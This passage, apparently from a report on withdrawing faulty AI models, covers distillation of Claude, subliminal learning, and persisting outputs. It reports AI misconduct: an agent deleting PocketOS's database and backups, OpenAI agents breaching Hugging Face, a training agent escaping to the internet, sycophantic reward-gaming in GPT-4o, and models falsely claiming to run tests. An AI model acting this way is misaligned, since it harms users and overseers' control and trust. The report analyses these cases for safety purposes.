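The companies used resellers that spread requests over many accounts and mixed them with ordinary customers' traffic. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

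The scale of distillation grew quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers December 2025 to August 2026. ThePrint reported that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators it linked to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) gives a total of nearly 200 million exchanges for five campaigns.

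At its peak rate, Alibaba would need little more than an hour to collect as many exchanges as DeepSeek did in its whole campaign. A developer that withdraws a faulty model after a week of public access cannot assume that nobody has distilled it. Limiting the first stage to customers whose identity the developer has checked gives distillers far fewer exchanges to train on.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and a count of exchanges does not measure how much the student models learned from them. But US agencies have made similar accusations. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) named six companies and sometimes matched teacher models with student models. Its dates are not entirely reliable. It includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August of that year.

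The agencies stated that Moonshot AI used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline that June. Moonshot has published the weights of both Kimi models. If the agencies are right, some of GPT-4o's and Fable 5's capabilities are now in files that nobody can recall, even though OpenAI and Anthropic never released the original models' weights.

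Anthropic argues that models distilled in this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, since a student trained on millions of coding answers would have few refusals to imitate. It might still pick up faults that appear in the collected answers, such as claiming to have run tests it never ran.

Developers can look for the repetitive requests that distillers send, and the three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without knowing why. These defences work only while someone is collecting outputs and have no effect on student models that already exist.

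### Subliminal learning

Filtering the training data does not always stop a distilled model from inheriting the original's faults along with its abilities. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that faults can be passed on even when the data has no visible connection with them.

In the best-known experiment in "Subliminal Learning" (Cloud et al., 2025), researchers told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls. They then asked it to continue lists of numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything else. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining replies and asked it in various ways to name its favourite animal. The copy chose the owl about 12% of the time before training and over 60% afterwards. Copies trained on numbers from a teacher that had not been told it loved owls showed no such increase.

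The researchers repeated the experiment with a more worrying trait. They fine-tuned a teacher to write insecure code, a kind of training that makes some models give malicious answers on other subjects too. The teacher produced lists of numbers, and the researchers removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious answers to harmless open-ended questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

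The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. A Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pick up the teacher's preferences. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently began from the same initial weights, could influence each other.

When a student and teacher share a base model, training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject tends to pull it towards the teacher's other traits as well. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step from the base towards the teacher's output, its weights change in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is Δ·(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|², which is never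 negative. A student with a different base has a different J, so the overlap can be negative.

Later work confirmed the effect but found it fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf, Barez and Brox, 2025) traced it to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those places out of the training removed most of the effect, and rephrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. Cloud and colleagues also found that only some animal preferences passed from teacher to student in an open-weight Qwen model.

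Subliminal learning is thus unlikely to carry hidden traits from Claude to Qwen, because they have different base models. It is a greater concern between models in the same family. Suppose the customer-service company built version 2 from version 1 and now uses version 2 to write practice conversations for version 3, deleting every conversation that mentions refunds. If version 3 also starts from version 1, it might still inherit the fault from the remaining conversations, and the company's filter would not detect a problem in them.

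### Tracing a model's ancestry

When an uploader does not say which model theirs was fine-tuned from, investigators can compare its weights with those of possible originals. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights are far closer to the original's than to those of a separately trained model. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can check, with little computation, whether two particular models were trained independently.

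Checking a whole site is harder, because an investigator looking for one model's descendants would have to compare it with more than 2 million public models on Hugging Face and keep checking as thousands more arrive. Even a test that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of unrelated models would produce about 2,000 false alarms, or four for every real descendant if the model had 500.

Knowing that two models are related does not show which came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses that problem for fine-tuned models within a family. Reconstructing a complete lineage tree is harder. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that no intermediate model is missing, but people delete models from public sites or never upload them.

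Merged models have several parents, which many methods do not allow for. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) tested 18 image generators, five of them merges. It gave every model the same 400 captions and compared the distances between the models' fingerprints with their known distances on the family tree. The correlation was 0.46, where 1 would mean that the two measures ranked all the pairs identically and 0 that they were unrelated. That is strong enough to suggest which possible ancestors to investigate, but not to prove one model's ancestry.

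Comparing weights directly does not work for identifying distilled models, because the student may have a different structure and share no weights with the teacher. Casper and colleagues mention a newer method that needs only a model's outputs and might help. They also point out that most methods have not been tested against people who deliberately disguise a model's origins.

A developer can prepare for tracing by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the model. Some watermarks are added by the procedure that chooses each word, which anyone running the model can switch off. Others are built into the weights, as a faint pattern of noise or an unusual response to a secret prompt. Casper and colleagues report that watermarks in a model's output can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging, quantisation or pruning, all of which are routine for open-weight models. Some watermarks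 in the weights are more durable but can still disappear when someone distils the model.

### After a descendant has been found

If the company proves that the shop's model descends from version 2, it can warn the shop and ask Hugging Face to remove the public copy, but it cannot shut down the model on the shop's computer. The shop may reasonably refuse to stop using the model, especially if its own training fixed the fault.

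Somebody would have to test each descendant for the fault. At ten minutes per model, testing all 151,448 Qwen derivatives would take one machine almost three years, or 100 machines about ten and a half days. The testers would also need a reliable way to trigger the fault. Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face already struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules.

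A distilled model that runs on another company's servers is technically easy to withdraw completely, but only that company can do it. Suppose Alibaba has trained a Qwen model on Claude's answers and serves it to customers. Alibaba could switch that service off within minutes, but if Anthropic withdrew Claude because of a fault, Alibaba would have a reason to act only if it found the same fault in its own model.

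## Outputs and harms that remain after withdrawal

Withdrawing a model stops it from giving new answers, but people and programs keep the ones it has already given. Even if every copy of version 2 of the customer-service model has stopped running, including those at the bank and the shop, customers may still find its invented refund rules in saved replies, web pages and old letters.

### Where old answers stay

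Many applications keep a cache, a store of earlier answers, because running a model costs money. If a customer asks a question that already has a stored answer, the program sends that answer without contacting the model. Some caches also match questions with similar meanings but different wording, so one bad answer can reach people who asked in many different ways.

Suppose 400 customers a day ask how long they have to return shoes, and the program keeps each answer for 30 days. If it stored version 2's invented answer just before the withdrawal, up to 12,000 more customers will receive it. The company won't find the problem in its records of which version answered each request, because the program answers these questions from storage without calling a model. The company can label stored answers with the version that wrote them and delete version 2's answers during the rollback, but its business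 customers may have caches of their own.

Answers are harder to remove once they are on the public web. In 2025, ChatGPT users who shared a conversation could tick a box that let search engines find it, and conversations containing personal details appeared on Google. OpenAI soon removed the option, calling it a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI was also working to remove the existing pages from search results.

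Google removed the pages from its search results, but the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, already had more than 100,000 of the conversations. Growtika, a marketing agency, gives this figure in its blog post *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed, Then Removed From Search, But Still Remain Online* (2025). 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reports a researcher's similar count, which covered Claude, Grok and other chatbots as well as ChatGPT.

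Shared Claude conversations appeared in Google searches in July 2026. They soon disappeared from the results, but Fortune (2026) found that many of the pages still opened for anyone who had the link. Anthropic pointed out that other services may archive whatever users make public.

In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI withdrew a feature, and the model was not at fault. But false answers on the same pages would have been just as hard to remove. OpenAI could delete only its own page, Google only the search result, and the Internet Archive only its saved copy.

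A model's answers also become part of other people's work. A programmer who accepts a model's code puts it into a product, where it keeps running after the developer withdraws the model. Suppose a company has 2,000 pieces of code from a withdrawn model, and 1% of them contain a security weakness. Only 20 need fixing, but the company doesn't know which, so it has to check all 2,000. At 15 minutes each, that takes 500 hours, assuming the company recorded which code came from the model.

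Documents are even harder to trace, because people copy sentences from a report into an email without noting where they came from. Some of this text ends up in the training data of later models, which may learn the withdrawn model's mistakes.

### What agents leave behind

The effects of an agent's actions also remain after the model is withdrawn, and some are easier to reverse than others. A customer can return many purchases, and a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can make a recipient forget an email they have read. Restoring the old code also does not undo what the new code did while it was running, such as charging customers twice.

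Long tasks are harder to undo because every step has to be reversible. If an agent takes ten steps and each independently has a 95% chance of being reversible, the chance that all ten are reversible is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and backups with a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have withdrawn the model in time to prevent it.

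Railway at first indicated that it could not recover PocketOS's deleted data, but Tom's Hardware reported that it later restored the data "apparently in full". Restoring the data could not recover the time that PocketOS and its customers had lost. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* describes how PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, spent hours helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

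Railway then changed its system so that requests like the agent's no longer delete data immediately. With a 48-hour delay, a customer who notices the mistake in time can cancel the deletion. If customers take 24 hours on average to notice, and those who haven't noticed yet are equally likely to do so in any hour, about 86% will notice before the data is gone. This protection works whichever model made the mistake and doesn't require anyone to withdraw the model.

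Agents can also harm people who never chose to use them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and exposed internal data. Stopping the agents did not undo the exposure, and Hugging Face still had to replace credentials and rebuild machines (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

### Harms that people can repair, compensate or neither

After a withdrawal, the developer and others can still repair a harm if they can put the victim back in roughly the position that person would have been in without it. If they can't, money may make up for the loss. Neither is possible if the victim is dead, if nobody can identify the victims, or if the loss is larger than anyone could pay.

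Most of the harm from the invented refund rules is repairable. If version 2 wrongly refused a customer $40, the company can pay the $40 and apologize. To know which customers to write to, it has to keep records of what the model told them, but someone could leak those records.

Whether a leak can be repaired depends on what was leaked. The ChatGPT conversations that Google indexed included API keys, which are passwords for software, and personal confessions with people's real names attached. The owner of a leaked key can cancel it and get a new one, but may need compensation if a thief has already used it. A medical history can't be replaced. Once an employer or a neighbour has read it, the most anyone can offer is compensation, and the person may never find out who read it.

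The harm from a false medical answer depends on how long someone acts on it. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a man that he can stop taking his blood-pressure tablets. If his doctor finds out a week later, the man can start taking them again, probably with no lasting effect. If he has a stroke first and loses the use of a hand, a court can award him money for lost earnings and care, but his hand may never recover. Withdrawing the chatbot doesn't help him if he never hears that the answer was wrong, because he'll go on following it.

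If the man dies, nobody can repair the harm or compensate him. His family can receive money for the income and support they have lost, but that compensates only their own loss. Governments put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide which safety measures are worth their cost. That helps a developer decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, but it doesn't let the developer make up for a death.

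Dangerous knowledge may do no harm for years. Suppose someone learns from a model how to make a pathogen more infectious. Withdrawing the model won't make that person forget or stop them from teaching others. If an attack follows, anyone could be a victim, and the damage could exceed the developer's entire worth.

Some dangerous knowledge loses its value. If an attacker learns of a weakness in a web browser from a model, the browser's maker can fix it, and the knowledge is then useless against everyone who installs the update. No comparable fix exists for the human body's vulnerability to pathogens, although vaccines can sometimes reduce the danger.

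These differences matter when a developer decides how large to make the first stage. The method by Li and colleagues adds all harm into a single number, so enough small overcharges would count the same as a death. A developer could instead measure repairable harm by the cost of repairing it and set a separate, much stricter limit on the chance of any harm that nobody can repair or compensate. A model that might do such harm needs more testing before anyone uses it, because even a quick withdrawal may come too late to protect the first person harmed.

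### Harms that appear after the rollout has widened

A staged rollout gives early warning only of harms that appear during the early stages. Suppose a coding model writes accounting software that works well until it runs the month-end calculations, so each fault stays hidden for 30 days. The developer gives the model to 10,000 people in the first week, 100,000 in the second, 500,000 in the third, and a million from the fourth week on.

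On average, the model writes one such fault for every 10,000 person-days of use, so it writes about one on the first day. That fault is discovered after about 30 days. By then the model has had 13.27 million person-days of use and has written about 1,300 other faults. Even if the developer withdraws the model that day, customers will keep finding faults for another month.

If the developer had kept the first stage at 10,000 people for the whole 30 days, the model would have written only about 30 faults before the first one appeared. But this works only if the developer can guess how long the harm takes to appear and is willing to wait. If bad medical advice shows its effects only after five years, few companies would hold a model at its first stage for that long.

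A developer in this position can widen the rollout while it keeps following the first users and leaves some people on the old model for comparison. If the first users start to do worse, the developer will at least know before most of the harm to later users appears. It can then warn those users, who may still have time to get their code or their health checked.

Other harms appear late because people change how they use the model. A feature may cause little trouble among a few thousand people but much more when its use suddenly spreads, especially if the people harmed are not users. This happened at the end of 2025 with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI.

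### Grok's sexualised images

Grok has a public account on X, Musk's social network, where people can ask it to alter a photo and it posts the result publicly. *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) reports that a new image-editing feature launched on 29 December 2025. Two days later Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and children in real photos.

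*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, between 31 December and 8 January. X would have learned little about the size of this increase from measurements taken in the first nine days.

Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 of Grok's posts and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked some of the results by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

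The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period, 29 December to 8 January. It counted images of men and children as well as women and classed about 65% of the sample as sexualised, which implies about three million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in those 11 days. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000 (101/20,000 × 4.6 million). Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

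The larger estimate does not show how many images depicted real people without their consent. The group's definition included people in swimwear, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the estimate did not separate altered photos of real people from images that Grok had invented. Even if only one in ten of the three million depicted a real person without consent, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

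X's first restriction limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users. It came on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues, and on 9 January according to others. This greatly reduced the number of new images, but Futurism pointed out that paying users could still digitally undress anyone, and that Grok's website still made such images for free. Non-subscribers could also still edit images on X, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026).

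On 14 January X announced a second restriction, which also applied to paying users. DW reported that X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. X also promised to block users from creating images of people in such clothing in places where that is illegal, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). Some countries had already blocked Grok altogether.

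The second restriction also left gaps. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's own app and website still let people make sexual images in private. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok would make sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented.

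X restricted what Grok could do but did not withdraw the model. Withdrawing it on 8 January would have stopped the outputs that the restrictions still allowed, but more than four million images were already public. X imposed its first restriction eight days after the craze began, and by then most of the images in both estimates existed.

X could have anticipated the danger, because people had been making fake nude images for years. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

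### What takedown rules can remove

Deleting the images took longer than restricting Grok. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the sample were still public on X. If the same share held for the whole estimate, about 6,700 such images were still up. Engadget added that anyone with an image's direct web address could still view it after X removed the post.

Some victims also had trouble getting X to act on their reports. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in November 2026 over sexualised images of her. She alleges that when she reported the images in early January, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). No court has ruled on her allegations.

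In the United States, the Take It Down Act now gives victims a firmer right to removal, but its rules for platforms took effect only on 19 May 2026, more than four months after the craze. A platform has 48 hours after receiving a valid request to remove an intimate image shared without consent, including one made with AI. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces these rules, can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation.

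Platforms can find copies by hashing, which turns an image file into a short code. The platform stores the code of each image it removes and checks the codes of new uploads against the list. The FTC also encourages platforms to share these codes, so that an image removed from one site cannot easily reappear on another. With the simplest kind of hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Other kinds can recognise a resized or slightly altered image, but they sometimes miss copies or flag images that are not copies.

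The Act also doesn't define "reasonable efforts", according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). A new image that Grok makes from the same photo is not an identical copy, so the victim may have to report it separately. The removal duty does not apply to email or broadband providers, according to the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026), and no platform can delete a picture that someone has saved on a phone. If 1,000 people an hour see an image and one in 1,000 saves it, 48 people will have a copy by the end of the 48-hour removal period.

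The UK's Online Safety Act duties were already in force during the craze. Platforms must have systems that minimise how long the most serious illegal content stays up, and must remove such content swiftly once they know about it. They must also update their risk assessment before making any significant change to their service. Ofcom (2026), the regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. However, the Act protects people in the UK and does not require a platform to remove images elsewhere.

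Removal also depends on someone finding the images. In June 2026, WIRED magazine found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported. xAI removed the images WIRED found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Less famous victims can't expect a magazine to look for images of them.

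Deleting an image stops new people from seeing it but doesn't undo the harm to the person shown from those who already have. Victims have to seek compensation for that harm. Clubic reported that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million. If all of that went to victims, it would come to only about €150 for each of the estimated three million images, although many of those may not show a real person.

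Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued over images, including some that abusers made from one girl's school yearbook and homecoming photos. In November, Oregon and Virginia also sued SpaceX, alleging that it gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, 2026). Ofcom had made no finding against X by mid-October (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission, which opened its own investigation on 26 January, had not reached a decision by early December.

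## How long past withdrawals took

Companies have withdrawn enough faulty models, features and updates to allow a rough comparison of how long it takes. The time is counted from when users are first exposed to the faulty version, and it has three stages. Detection ends when the company recognises the fault, decision ends when it chooses to withdraw the version, and execution ends when the last users are off it.

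In many of the documented cases, the fault was in the instructions or software around the model, not in its weights. The company still had to notice the fault, decide what to do and undo a change.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI published a day-by-day account of how it launched and rolled back its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

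OpenAI launched the update because a small group of test users liked it, overruling the expert testers who felt something was off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the expert testers did not name it and were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI later said launching was "the wrong call".

The test users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn thumbs-ups and then used thumbs-ups to help judge it. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and testing.

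OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. It spent the next two days monitoring early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, which OpenAI expected to reduce much of the harm quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who pointed out that instructions cannot easily reverse a habit that training has built into the weights.

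On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Free users had the earlier version back by Tuesday morning, and Altman said paying users would have it later that day.

The whole process took about five days, with about three for detection, less than one for the decision, and about one for execution. Restoring the old version for everyone took roughly as long as rolling out the new one.

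The rollback worked, but the staged rollout had already failed to catch the problem. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group, but it measured the wrong things and overruled testers who had noticed something off. It then expanded the release from a small group to everyone in about a day, so its two days of monitoring began only after the last stage was over. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

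If OpenAI had kept the update at 5% of users that weekend, it would have exposed about a twentieth as many people. It might also have taken longer to notice the problem, since the small group of users who got the update earlier had been happy with it. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it, so users had no particular reason to look for a change.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would sometimes add an earlier trial for volunteers who would give direct feedback. These volunteers would at least know they were trying something new.

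### Faults that anyone could see

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of unveiling it in March 2016. Microsoft intended Tay to learn from talking with strangers on Twitter and similar networks. Fortune (2016) reported that within 24 hours, pranksters, many of them from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, had started offensive conversations with it. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes how Tay came to deny the Holocaust.

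Microsoft had switched Tay off by then, at first only to make "adjustments". By Friday it had decided to keep Tay offline until it was confident it could prevent a repeat. Because Microsoft had already paused the chatbot, the company could spend two days on the longer-term decision without exposing anyone else to Tay.

Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, on 15 November 2022. It closed the demonstration about two days later, on 17 November, after users showed that Galactica produced false but authoritative-sounding scientific text. Meta had also published the model's weights and left them available to researchers, so it withdrew only the demonstration.

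Google took three weeks to stop its Gemini chatbot from making inaccurate images of people. It added image generation on 1 February 2024, when the chatbot was still called Bard. Google had tried to make sure the images showed a range of people, but the model did this even for historical scenes, and produced racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google acknowledged the problem on 21 February and stopped Gemini from generating any images of people the next day, while the rest of the chatbot kept running. It restored the feature for images of people in late August, at first only for some paying users.

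The fault in those images was obvious, but it appeared only when someone asked for a historical scene. That may be why it went uncorrected for almost three weeks, even though Google then dealt with it in a day.

In July 2025, xAI had to silence Grok's public account on X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed some code and accidentally restored old instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, in some cases without prompting.

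xAI noticed on the morning of 8 July and disabled the account 16 hours after the change, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). That puts the end of the clock at about 3 p.m. Pacific time. If "morning" means between 6 a.m. and noon, detection took 7 to 13 hours, and the decision and execution took the other 3 to 9.

xAI's staff also ran experiments to find out which lines in the instructions were responsible. If they waited for the results before disabling the account, they spent hours on a diagnosis they needed for the repair but not for stopping the posts.

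### Faults in the systems that run Claude

Anthropic took far longer to deal with three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that all three were in the systems that run the model, not in its weights.

One fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set these servers up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once, and ordinary requests sent to them got worse answers. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

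The harm was uneven because once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, the same user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one message misrouted during the episode.

Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own services and Google's cloud by 16 September. Amazon's cloud was still receiving it when Anthropic published its account.

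Another fault, caused by a setting Anthropic introduced on 25 August, made Claude occasionally insert out-of-place tokens, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. It affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, mentions an earlier Anthropic notice about serving faults that affected the two Opus models for 56.5 hours, which fits these dates.

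The remaining fault was in a fast approximate method that Anthropic used to find the most probable candidates for Claude's next token. On Google's chips, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the defect. In late August 2025, engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

The errors depended on details such as how many requests the system was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic rolled the change back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and, after noticing user reports that matched the fault, for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled it back for Sonnet 4, although it had been unable to reproduce the fault there.

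### Why Anthropic took so long to notice

Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August because the complaints were growing more frequent.

Anthropic tries changes on small canary groups, but its tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer may still be right. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not reported. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

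Such a signal can be faint, as an invented example shows. Suppose users mark 2% of normal answers as bad and 10% of the answers from wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to wrong servers, the overall share of bad marks rises from 2% to 2.064%. A company would need about 190,000 ratings to be reasonably sure that the rise was not chance. If 20 times as many requests (16%) go to wrong servers, the share rises to 3.28%, and the company needs about 480 ratings, or roughly 1/400 as many.

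Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working from broken versions of its systems. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, because a fault can appear after launch without any change to the model.

### Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026 three more changes made Claude seem worse, this time in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives when each one began and ended. API customers were not affected.

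On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude Code does before it answers. At the higher setting, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests suggested that the lower setting would be much faster for most tasks and only slightly less intelligent.

Users soon complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. On 7 April, after 34 days, Anthropic restored the higher default. It had made the change deliberately and told users about it, so it did not have to search for the cause. Much of the delay seems to have come from trying to make the change work.

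On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to make Claude Code more efficient. If a user left a session idle for over an hour, the program was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, but it kept clearing it at every later turn. Claude continued working but increasingly lacked any record of why it had chosen its actions. Users noticed that it had become forgetful and repetitive.

The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, so staff needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April, after 15 days. Anthropic later had two of its models review the code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Better automated review may therefore catch some such faults before they make a withdrawal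 necessary.

The shortest of the three episodes began on 16 April, when Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 and added an instruction to Claude Code limiting final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. But staff were already investigating users' complaints, so they removed individual lines of the instructions and ran a broader set of tests. In one test, the new line lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic removed it on 20 April, after four days.

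Anthropic promised gradual rollouts, broader tests and "soak periods" for future changes that might make Claude less intelligent. Soak periods give problems time to appear before the next step.

### Stopping a research model

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, gives a much shorter time for research systems, saying the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene. This doesn't include the time taken to decide. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

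An incident two months earlier took far longer to stop. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training reached the public internet and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first question got through, and a staff member acknowledged it within three minutes. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it kept going. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. That was about 2 hours and 40 minutes after the first question got through.

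The difference between two and a half hours and 35 seconds doesn't show how much OpenAI has cut its response time, because the longer figure includes any time staff spent deciding what to do, while the shorter one starts once they have decided. If staff had decided to stop the run as soon as they acknowledged the alert, a 35-second halt would have ended it about 16 minutes after the first query. If they had needed two hours to decide, the faster halt would have saved less than half an hour.

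The 35 seconds also apply only to research workloads, such as training and evaluation, not to the models that answer ChatGPT's users. OpenAI can stop a research job without replacing it with another model or keeping a service running for customers. Even if OpenAI could have restored the old GPT-4o instantly in April 2025, its response would still have taken about four days instead of five.

### The times side by side

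The table gives the times for all these cases. Where only a combined time is known for decision and execution, it appears under "Decision".

| Case | Detection | Decision | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Under 24 hours |
| Galactica's public demonstration, 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 2 days |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Up to 20 days | About 1 day, with execution | Unknown | About 21 days |
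| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 3 days | Under 1 day | About 1 day | About 5 days |
| Grok's account on X, July 2025 | About 7–13 hours | About 3–9 hours, with execution | Unknown | 16 hours |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers, 2025 | About 3–4 weeks | Unknown | Unknown | 30 days to the first fix, up to 42 on Anthropic's own services |
| Claude's misplaced tokens, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 3 days (Opus 4 and 4.1), 8 days (Sonnet 4) |
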